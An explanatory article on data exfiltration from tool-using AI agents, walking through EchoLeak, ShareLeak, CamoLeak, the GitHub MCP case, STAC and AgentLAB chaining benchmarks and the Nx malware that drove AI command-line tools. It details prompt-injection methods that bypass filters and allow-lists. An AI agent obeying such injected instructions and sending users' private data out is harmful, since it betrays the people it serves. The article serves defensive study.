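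Excessive agency can also exist without tool misuse, which requires the agent to do something. A summariser that never uses its send function still has excessive agency. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes tools that exceed an agent's purpose from harm that arises when an agent combines tools, where "No single invocation is inherently unsafe". In its example, an agent reads a file, processes the content and writes the result, which lets whoever controls the input file write files of their choosing. The paper adds that the risks it describes often compound, as they do in Snyk's help desk.

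For the supplier email, the company needs a rule that lets the assistant read the rival's quote and write to the more expensive supplier, but not include the quote in the email. Neither server can enforce that rule alone, because the file server has no record of the email and the mail server has no record of the quote.

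## Data leaving through permitted output channels

The office assistant leaked the rival's price by email, but it could have done so without a mail tool. An exfiltration channel is any output through which data can reach someone who should not have it, including web requests and the images and links in an assistant's answers. The agent, the software that displays its answer, or the user who reads the answer can complete the transfer.

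### Who completes the transfer

Data leaves when an agent makes a tool call that contains it. The agent can put the data in an email, a public post or a code commit (a saved change to a shared repository), which exposes it to everyone who can read that message, post or commit.

Fetching a web page can also send data out. A program has to send the page's address to the web server, and the end of an address can hold almost any text. This channel is easier to overlook, because a company may think of fetching a page as only reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who owns a site can trick an agent into requesting an address on that site with a password added to the end, and then read the password in the log, even if the page is blank.

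In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the attacker emailed an employee instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions were for the agent to find the employee's name and address in the inbox, then open what looked like a staff directory at a URL containing those details. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so it left no evidence on the customer's own network, according to the researchers' report, which The Record quotes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in all the researchers' repeated controlled tests.

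An agent with no tool for sending data can still leak it through the software that displays its answers. If an answer refers to an image on the web, the chat window fetches the image, and the image's address can carry data. Messaging apps also fetch linked pages to show previews. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that an agent answering through Telegram or Slack can therefore leak data as soon as its reply appears. Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that the developer of a Slack app can switch off previews for the messages the app posts.

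Without images or link previews, the attacker needs the user to click a link. The agent puts the data in the link's address, and the user's browser sends the data when it opens the link. This is the least reliable route for an attacker, but the user may click because the link appears in an answer from an assistant they trust.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrated this route in August 2024. Slack AI answers questions by searching a workplace's messages. A developer had stored an API key in a private channel that only they could open. An attacker with an account in the same workspace created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages. Slack AI followed the attacker's instruction and showed an error message with a link for logging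 in again. The link led to the attacker's site and contained the key in its address. The answer cited only the developer's private channel, so nothing pointed to the attacker's message.

PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that every member of a workspace can search public channels by design. The second point was true, but the key had come from a private channel. Slack AI had read it with the developer's access, so no access control had failed. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its account, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

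### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has collected dozens of such cases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three features they share: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison claims that if an agent has all three, an attacker can "easily trick it" into sending private data out.

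The three features make theft possible but do not guarantee it, because the model may not follow the attacker's instructions. Willison argues that an attacker can keep rephrasing them. Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

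It is less clear that each feature is necessary. Data theft requires access to private data, but some other harms do not. In a second demonstration, PromptArmor got Slack AI to show a phishing link to a user who asked for a summary of a manager's messages. The link did not need to contain any private data.

An outsider who can reach an agent only through what it reads needs untrusted content to steer it, but an agent that reads only trusted content can still leak data. The bank's research agent leaked client records to someone who asked for them, and the office assistant revealed the rival's price with no attacker at all.

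Some form of external communication is always necessary, because the data has to reach someone who isn't entitled to it. "External" has to mean outside the group entitled to the data, which may be much smaller than the company. For example, the bank's agent wrote the client records to an internal table that the attacker could read. "Communication" also has to include the images and links in an answer, because otherwise Slack AI would not have counted as capable of external communication.

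The trifecta depends on the whole set of tools, so a review of each tool alone can miss it. A user might connect a file search one month and a web browser the next, and only the two together create the risk. A single mail tool can supply all three features if it both reads and sends. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. The office assistant cannot follow this advice because its job is to read private files and a supplier's email and then write back.

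### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found in January 2025 that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The flaw, EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) called the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", one of several labels analysts have applied to it.

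*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the first of OWASP's fixes for the mail summariser was already in place. The attacker therefore had to get the data out through Copilot's answer, past four defences.

The first defence was a classifier that checked incoming content for prompt injection. The attacker's email passed because it read like an ordinary business request to the employee and did not mention an AI assistant. In it, the attacker asked for confidential project material and wrote that, for compliance reasons, the reply should not refer to the email. Copilot's answer therefore gave the employee no sign that an outsider's message had influenced it.

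The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. To answer, Copilot searched the employee's mail and files and put the matching passages into the model's context. If the search returned the attacker's email, the context then contained both the attacker's instructions and the company's confidential text. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to do anything unusual.

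The instructions led Copilot to write a link to the attacker's server, with confidential details in the address. A second defence, Microsoft's link filter, was supposed to remove outside links from answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows a link's address to appear either directly after the linked words or in a separate reference further down. The filter removed only the direct form, so a link in the reference form stayed in the answer, but the employee still had to click it.

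Markdown also allows references for images, and these passed the filter too. The chat window would try to fetch the image as soon as it displayed the answer, so the attacker no longer needed the user to click a link. But a third defence, the content security policy, lists the domains from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

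A Microsoft Teams service was on the list. It accepted a web address, fetched whatever was there, and returned it for use in a preview. The attacker had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and contained the attacker's own address, with the stolen data at the end. The browser allowed the request because it went to Microsoft. The service then requested the attacker's address, and the data arrived in the attacker's log.

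The last defence was the employee's own attention, and all the employee could have noticed was a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and customers did not have to do anything. It reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

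According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. If Microsoft had closed only the Teams relay, an employee who clicked the link would still have sent the data.

Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences against prompt injection. Deterministic blocking is more dependable than a classifier because it works the same way even when an attacker has fooled the model. But it covers only known methods, and nobody had reported the Teams relay before Aim Labs did. A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another attack chain in Copilot's enterprise version. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365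 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an employee's click on a malicious link could expose emails, security codes and private files.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Two disclosures from April 2026 concern agents that could send email. Capsule Security found similar flaws in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building company agents, and Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacker needed only a form that the company had opened to the public, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

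In ShareLeak, the Copilot Studio case, the attacker typed instructions into a comment field on a SharePoint form. When the agent processed the submission, it followed them and sent company data to the attacker through its connected email action. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, Microsoft's injection filter and data loss policies detected the exfiltration but did not block it. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-21520, and the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, appeared on January 22, 2026.

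In the PipeLeak attack, instructions submitted through a form for potential customers to leave their details for a sales team led Salesforce's Agentforce agent to email out other customers' records in bulk. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). Claw Times reports that Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send.

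Microsoft could fix EchoLeak by changing how Copilot displayed answers, without removing anything its customers used much. A sales agent, however, may well need to email customers, so Salesforce kept the email channel and added human review before messages are sent. In OWASP's terms, this reduced the agent's autonomy but not its functionality.

### Why lists of approved destinations leak

A company can also keep the channel open but limit it to an allow-list of destinations. This stops the simplest attacks, in which the agent contacts a server unknown to the company. But the list consists of domains, and a domain doesn't reliably identify who receives the data.

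Some approved sites pass requests on to other addresses, and a check that looks only at the first domain approves these requests. The Teams service passed requests on in EchoLeak. OpenAI gives the more common example of redirects, in which a trusted site immediately forwards the visitor to another address. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that used such a redirect on Anthropic's domain.

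Other approved sites store data for many customers, who can include the attacker. Claude can run code in a sandbox that was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers, and those servers accept file uploads from anyone with an account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which injected instructions had Claude save a user's past conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's account. Because the file went to Anthropic's approved servers, a rule to block the upload would have to check whose account received it.

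Lists of allowed domains also go out of date. According to Varonis, Agentforce's content security policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could buy it. In the earlier ForcedLeak attack, instructions in a sales form made the agent put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image on that domain.

Vendors have responded by approving exact addresses instead of whole domains. An agent that can open only existing addresses cannot leak a password by adding it to the end of one. OpenAI keeps an index of public web pages, built without access to users' conversations, and ChatGPT can open any address in the index automatically. For other addresses, it looks for a different site or warns the user. This prevents the agent from writing data into an address, but the agent can still convey data through its choice of which addresses to open.

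### How much a choice of address can carry

Suppose an attacker owns 26 fixed pages, one for each letter, and all of them are on the approved list. The attacker instructs the agent to spell out a secret by opening the page for each of its letters in order. The agent never changes an address, and the attacker reads the secret from the order of visits in the log.

Information theory measures how much each visit reveals in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a choice among *n* equally likely addresses carries log₂ *n* bits, or about 4.7 bits for 26 addresses. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so sending it takes five requests. Four requests carry only 18.8 bits (26⁴ = 456,976 possible sequences), and five carry 23.5 bits (26⁵ = 11,881,376).

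| Approved addresses the attacker can use | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

These numbers are minimums, and to reach them with 26 or 36 addresses, the agent would have to convert the code into another number system. The published attacks use one address per character, which is easier for a model to follow and takes six requests for a six-digit code.

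Attackers have bypassed three different address rules in this way. GitHub loads outside images through its own relay, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has cryptographically signed, so Copilot Chat could not create a working address itself. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how, in June 2025, a researcher had GitHub sign one address for every letter and symbol in advance. Hidden instructions then made Copilot Chat display private text as a row of invisible images, and the order of the image requests spelled out the text.

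OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* attack got around that rule by supplying a list of ready-made addresses. Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16.

In the third, more recent case, Claude's web tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links letter by letter. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer, according to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*.

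OpenAI's index makes this harder because the attacker's pages must already be public and indexed, but anyone with an established website can easily meet that requirement. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a larger blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. It adds that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the weakness.

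Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, but this does little to protect short secrets. Five visits to 26 pages without repeats can still produce 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 7,893,600 different sequences, more than the 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes. Radware's attack also used a separate address for each character in each position. With that method, a six-digit code requires 60 addresses, and the agent can leak it by visiting six of them once each, in any order.

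A limit on the number of requests protects long documents. If each request carries one character, a contract of 60,000 characters would take 60,000 requests, and a cap of fifty per task would stop almost all of it. But the same cap would let through a password, a login code or the name of a company's takeover target.

### What closing a channel costs

GitHub ended CamoLeak in August 2025 by disabling images in Copilot Chat. This closed the image channel however an attacker encoded the data, but users lost diagrams and screenshots in answers. Anthropic stopped Claude's web tool from following links on the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer go from a report's landing page to the report itself unless a search returns the report's address or the user supplies it.

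Such rules would restrict the office assistant more, because it got the address of the supplier's price list from an email. Under Anthropic's rule, the assistant could not open the list until the employee pasted in the address. OpenAI's index would probably not contain a price list meant for one customer, so the employee would see a warning. OpenAI acknowledges that people who see frequent warnings can learn to click through them without thinking. A domain list that included the supplier would let the assistant fetch the price list, but it would also allow any redirect on the supplier's site.

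Warnings are more useful when they show the data at stake. OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in what the agent is about to send to a third party. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. An employee who sees a salary figure in a request for a price list has a good reason to refuse. Showing the data helps less when it leaks in small pieces, because a request for page seven of an attacker's site looks harmless even if the seven is the first digit of a login code.

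Email is harder to restrict because the assistant's job is to write to people outside the company. The company could let the assistant email only suppliers already in the purchasing system. That would prevent a case like ShareLeak, where the files went to a stranger, but it would not have kept the rival's price from the supplier who received it, because that supplier would have been on the list.

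## Chains of calls that are each permitted

The agent leaked the rival's price through two ordinary calls, one to read a quote and one to write to a supplier. The company would never have agreed to what the two calls did together.

A harmful chain is a sequence of tool calls that together produce a result the system's owner would have refused if asked directly, even though the access rules allow each call and each one looks ordinary to a reviewer who sees only that call and its arguments. Whether a call looks ordinary depends on how much the reviewer can see. For example, a reviewer who reads only the file name of an email attachment may miss a problem that opening the file would reveal.

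The tools in such a chain work as intended. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) distinguishes these chains from attacks in which someone makes small edits to several of an agent's add-ons. The edited add-ons cause harm only when they run together.

### Where the harm lies

In some chains, anyone who knows the context can see that the last call is harmful. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds a strategy document, looks up a contact and emails the document to that person. Office workers do all three every day, but here the document is confidential and the contact is a senior manager at a possible competitor. A reviewer who knows those two facts can refuse the email without judging the earlier calls.

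In other chains, the harm comes from the combined effect of the calls. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into an archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old archives to save disk space. Deleting either copy is safe while the other exists, but the agent deletes both and the document is lost. A reviewer who checked for other copies could still stop the last deletion. When an agent reveals a login code by opening one web page per digit, a reviewer has no similar chance to step in, because no single visit gives the code away.

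An earlier call can also change what a later one does. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. The command that runs it is the same whether the file contains a real patch or an attacker's program, so a reviewer has to know where the file came from.

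### The GitHub case

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change them through a user's account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) showed how a stranger could use an agent to access private repositories.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one with instructions asking for information about the project's author. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

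The agent listed the issues and read the planted one. It followed the instructions in that issue, reading the private repositories and then opening a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public repository. Anyone on the internet could read the pull request, which contained the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The account's owner was allowed to read the private repositories and to post on the public one. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, which had access to private data because it works under the user's account. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, classifies the case as a chain of tools that each comply with policy. One server supplied all the tools, so the risk does not depend on combining products from different companies.

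A reviewer could have recognised the last call, the pull request, as harmful. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers who check each action can avoid the attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem with changes to the server alone. It advised users to limit an agent to the repositories it needs, and proposed a rule that allows only one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the agent when it moved from the public repository to a private one, but it would also stop a developer's agent from copying a fix between two projects.

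GitHub has since made several changes to the server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced checks for credentials, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. These checks protect passwords and keys, but not other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and other hidden text by default, which does not stop instructions written in visible text. The same release let users choose individual tools, so someone who needs only two common ones no longer has to load all 27 tools in the groups that contain them.

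It also added an optional lockdown mode, which hides text on public repositories written by people who aren't allowed to change the code. This would have kept the planted issue away from the model, but it would also have hidden honest bug reports from strangers, and the user had asked the agent to read the open issues. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* records a flaw later found in the mode. When several people shared one server, the server ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

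### STAC

The researchers behind the GitHub demonstration wrote its single chain by hand. Li and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built a system that produces chains automatically, using a method they called Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC). In their test, the attacker is the agent's own user or someone who has taken over the user's account. The attacker knows all the tools and data in advance and does not use prompt injection.

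One language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. A second stage runs the calls in the test environment and repairs any that fail. Another model then writes innocent-looking requests that would lead to every call except the last. These requests and the results of the calls form an invented conversation, so the agent under test starts with a history in which it seems to have already cooperated. An attacking model then has three turns to persuade the agent to make the final call.

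The researchers created 483 cases and tested them on eight models, the newest from the time of GPT-4.1. After three turns, the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and in 93.4% with GPT-4.1. The lowest rate was 77.8%, for the small model Magistral, which was sometimes not capable enough to finish the task. The rate of explicit refusals averaged about 1%.

The chain itself accounts for only part of this success. On 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single disguised request for the same final result, with no invented history, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The agents were therefore fairly easy to persuade to take harmful actions even without the chain, which added about 22 percentage points.

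The environments were also simulations, written in Python. Four were fairly complex, covering banking, travel, office work and spam filtering, and 62 were simpler. GPT-4.1 planned the chains, ran the attacks and judged the results, and a case counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 gave it the top score for progress towards the goal. The calls did change the simulated environment, which makes invented successes less likely, but Li and colleagues leave human checks of the verdicts to future work.

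They also tried the method on working file and browser tools, with an attacker who saw only the tools' descriptions. Over 32 matched tasks, the method succeeded against GPT-4.1 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain. These figures better indicate what an outsider could do, though the sample is small.

Li and colleagues tested five defences on GPT-4.1, all of them in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

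| Defence | Attacks that succeeded by the first turn | By the third turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Special characters marking the user's text | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Lessons drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

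Asking the model to weigh harms and benefits helped most at first, but with two more turns the attacker succeeded nearly as often as it had without this defense. Giving the model lessons from earlier attacks remained more effective, though it had an advantage because those attacks took place in the same environments.

Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defence succeeded less often. Against the instruction to weigh harms, their final success rate was 79.5%, compared with 86.7% for attackers who did not know the wording. They abandoned the natural flow of the conversation to argue around the defence, which gave the agent more reason to be suspicious.

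All five defences depend on the model's own judgement. The researchers did not test controls outside the model, such as asking a person to confirm a deletion or comparing the files before and after a call, but they recommend both for future work.

### AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models. The benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of long attack, including tool chaining. Its tasks fit the definition of a harmful chain better than STAC's in one respect, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused when it saw them stated openly.

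GPT-5.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked. An open model with its safety training removed wrote the requests and could revise any that failed. The table compares tool chaining with persuasion, in which the attacker uses a false persona or cover story to talk the agent into doing the whole harmful task. It also gives the results of chaining against two defences: a safety reminder in the system prompt, and Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful requests.

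| Model | Persuasion | Tool chaining | Chaining, with reminder | Chaining, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted persuasion far better than chaining. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that teaches models to recognise a harmful task but not its harmless-looking parts. That is probably part of the reason, but the chaining attacker also had up to 20 turns, compared with seven for the persuading attacker.

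Llama Guard cut the success rate of chaining attacks by about half on several models. It looks for harmful requests, so many of the requests in these chains were probably not as harmless as the definition requires. In one published example, the text the attacker adds to a file is dangerous by itself, so checking that call alone could have stopped the chain. The benchmark measures how often attacks succeed and how many turns they take, but not how many legitimate requests the filter would block.

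Wang and colleagues, from the same university laboratory, ran STAC against GPT-5.1, and every attack in their main test succeeded when there was no defence. They then added a monitor, a small model that keeps notes on security-relevant events and checks each proposed call against them. Success fell to 8.3%, or 12.5% when the attacker knew the design and tried to manipulate both its notes and its verdict. Even after training, the same small model did worse with the full history instead of notes, letting through 16.7% of attacks and blocking more legitimate work.

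The monitor let the agent finish 17 of 18 ordinary tasks (94.4%), which is a small sample. None of these experiments covers a model released in 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often the same chains would work on current agents.

### Sixty-four million sequences

A company cannot practically review every sequence of tool calls before deployment. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and makes six calls. Any tool can come at any step, and order matters because reading a secret file after sending an email is less dangerous than reading it before, so there are 20⁶ = 64,000,000 possible sequences. A reviewer who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 533 years. With one more tool, there would be 21⁶ = 85,766,121 sequences.

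These counts ignore the calls' arguments, which often make a chain harmful. The office assistant's four tools allow 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six calls, few enough that a team could read them all. But "search files, then send mail" describes both the correct reply about a contract's renewal date and the leak of the rival's price, so the team would have to approve that sequence or give up the assistant.

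The usual reply is that most sequences need no review, such as six weather lookups in a row or any chain that never touches anything private or powerful. Wu and colleagues tested this on 20 open-source agent programs with about 50 tools each. They started from the tools that can do something dangerous, such as run a command or query a database, and worked backwards to the tools that could feed them data. This left about 119 candidate chains per program, whereas 50 tools allow 125,000 sequences of just three calls. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool.

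The search covered five kinds of technical flaw, which do not include emailing a confidential price. More than 119 chains are therefore worth reviewing, but they are probably still a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

On data theft, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) searched 12,230 tools on public MCP servers for any that could take in outside text, read private data or send data out. These are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The study confirmed 487, 406 and 190 tools in these roles, or 1,062 different tools (8.7%), since a few fill more than one role. The true share may be higher, because a first pass flagged 5,666 tools and the researchers counted only those that worked in a live test. Choosing one tool for each role gives about 37.6 million combinations, but they all follow the same path from outside text to private data to an exit, so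 a reviewer can consider that path once.

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, tried this approach on a catalogue of 32 tools. People wrote 16 policies stating, among other things, how sensitive a tool's data is and whether the tool can send data outside. Software then worked out which combinations to allow, so nobody had to review the 4,960 possible sets of three tools by hand. The software blocked 90.7% of those sets in its strict default mode and 47.4% in a looser one.

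In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, so the system would refuse to start an office assistant that searches files and answers suppliers. Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can recover from blocking too much but not from blocking too little, and they suggest splitting long jobs into shorter chains. To answer the supplier's question, one session could look up the contract and another could write the email, but someone would still have to decide to let the renewal date pass between them but not the rival's price.

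## Attacks that use software already present

Security teams had to deal with harm from permitted actions long before AI agents existed. Some intruders use the administration tools already on a company's machines, which security specialists call "living off the land". This leaves much less to detect than bringing in malware, which may set off the antivirus software.

Campbell and Graeber (2013) introduced the term in *Living Off the Land*, a conference talk. Both had worked on US government teams that test networks by attacking them. Security products and administrators were looking for attackers' tools, so the easiest way for attackers to hide was to use tools Microsoft had made. Administrators use PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, to automate their work. With some scripts, an attacker can also use it to record keystrokes, take screenshots and move to other machines without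 installing a new program.

Volunteers catalogue Windows programs that are useful for these attacks. The LOLBAS project's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* requires each listed file to carry Microsoft's signature and have "unexpected" functionality. For example, certutil manages security certificates but can also download files. The project generally leaves out programs that attackers use only for their intended purpose.

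### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, issued in February 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, describes the group's break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

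A typical intrusion starts with a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall. The group then obtains an administrator's credentials and logs in to other machines through the ordinary remote desktop service. It uses PowerShell to search the event logs for particular users. Windows locks the account database while the server that manages the network's accounts is running, so the group has Windows make a snapshot of the disk and copies the database from that. The database holds hashed passwords, which the group probably cracks on its own computers.

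From then on, the group can log in as real employees. It rarely needs malware, although investigators found a password-stealing program and disguised software for relaying traffic. In one network, it probably copied the database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current. It may have avoided using some stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would look odd.

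CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) explains why defenders miss these attacks. Administrators use the same programs every day, so companies often allow them for everyone, and security software vendors may assume they are safe. CISA's test teams use these techniques to break into networks, and defenders rarely notice.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, uses the phrase "living off the agent" for attacks that direct an AI agent a company already trusts. According to Aviatrix, the attacker uses the agent's own tools and supplies no malicious program. The office assistant fits this description because the employer approved its mail tool, the assistant logs in with the employee's real account, and a harmful email to a supplier resembles the ordinary ones it sends every week.

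The resemblance also makes investigations harder. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, 68% of respondents could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity. Zeki Turedi of the security company CrowdStrike argues in the same article that agents are more dangerous than PowerShell because they can reach more of a company's systems. How much an agent can reach depends on what the company connects to it, and an assistant with four tools can reach much less than an administrator's command line.

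Attackers who abuse a program on the LOLBAS list usually use a function that its users don't need. A company that stops certutil from downloading files can still manage its certificates. But an attacker who has the office assistant email a contract to a stranger is using the mail tool for its intended purpose.

Volt Typhoon's operators had to break in first, then type commands, read the results and try again. Some of their commands looked like experiments. But someone who attacks an agent through indirect prompt injection may need only to put text where the agent will read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a 2026 demonstration in which instructions hidden in an open-source library made Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run malicious code. The user had only asked the agent to review the library, in a mode that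 approves actions automatically. The attack worked with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Such an attacker gives up control in exchange, because the agent chooses the steps. The agent may refuse, misunderstand or search the wrong folder, and the attacker cannot correct it. But it can also adapt to a computer the attacker has never seen.

Agents also give defenders an advantage, because an agent usually has a stated task. Defenders can compare its tool calls with the user's request, whereas a PowerShell command doesn't show why someone ran it. Aviatrix recommends looking for calls out of proportion to the task, such as reading a private login key when the user asked for a summary of a web page. This check works best for narrow requests and fails when the attacker writes the task. It would probably have missed the leak of the rival's price, since the employee had asked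 the assistant to write to that supplier about prices.

### From Copilot to the Nx packages

Zenity's Michael Bargury applied the phrase to AI assistants in an August 2024 talk called "Living off Microsoft Copilot". Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* includes a tool for attackers who have already taken over an employee's account. The tool has Copilot find the employee's closest colleagues, important documents and password-reset emails, then write each colleague a phishing message in the employee's style. This resembles the older technique, except that the attacker uses Copilot instead of PowerShell.

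Other demonstrations started from outside the company. In one, an attacker's email made Copilot give the wrong bank details while still citing the employee's genuine file. In *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024), Bargury called this equivalent to running code on someone else's machine, because Copilot follows instructions and performs operations. The researchers also found ten security mechanisms inside Copilot, some of which scanned inputs and outputs. Five months later, Aim Labs got past several such defences with EchoLeak.

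Criminals used installed agents on a large scale in August 2025. Nx is a popular set of tools for building software, which developers download from the npm package registry. An attacker stole a credential for publishing Nx packages and released versions containing malware. These versions were available for just over five hours, according to Ashish Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity. Kurmi called the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and data theft.

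The malware's ordinary code collected passwords and access tokens. It also checked whether the developer had installed the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started them with their permission prompts switched off and asked them to list files that might be valuable. The malware then published what it had collected in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, so the attacker did not need a server to receive the data.

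Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined data from more than a thousand of the leaks and found that the AI step failed more often than it worked:

- About half the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Some of these tools could not run because of missing credentials, exhausted credit or an approval that the user had never given.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attacker changed the wording during the attack, and a version that described the search as a "penetration test" led to refusals.
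- Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because its default settings kept it inside the current project's folder.
- In many other runs, the agent searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

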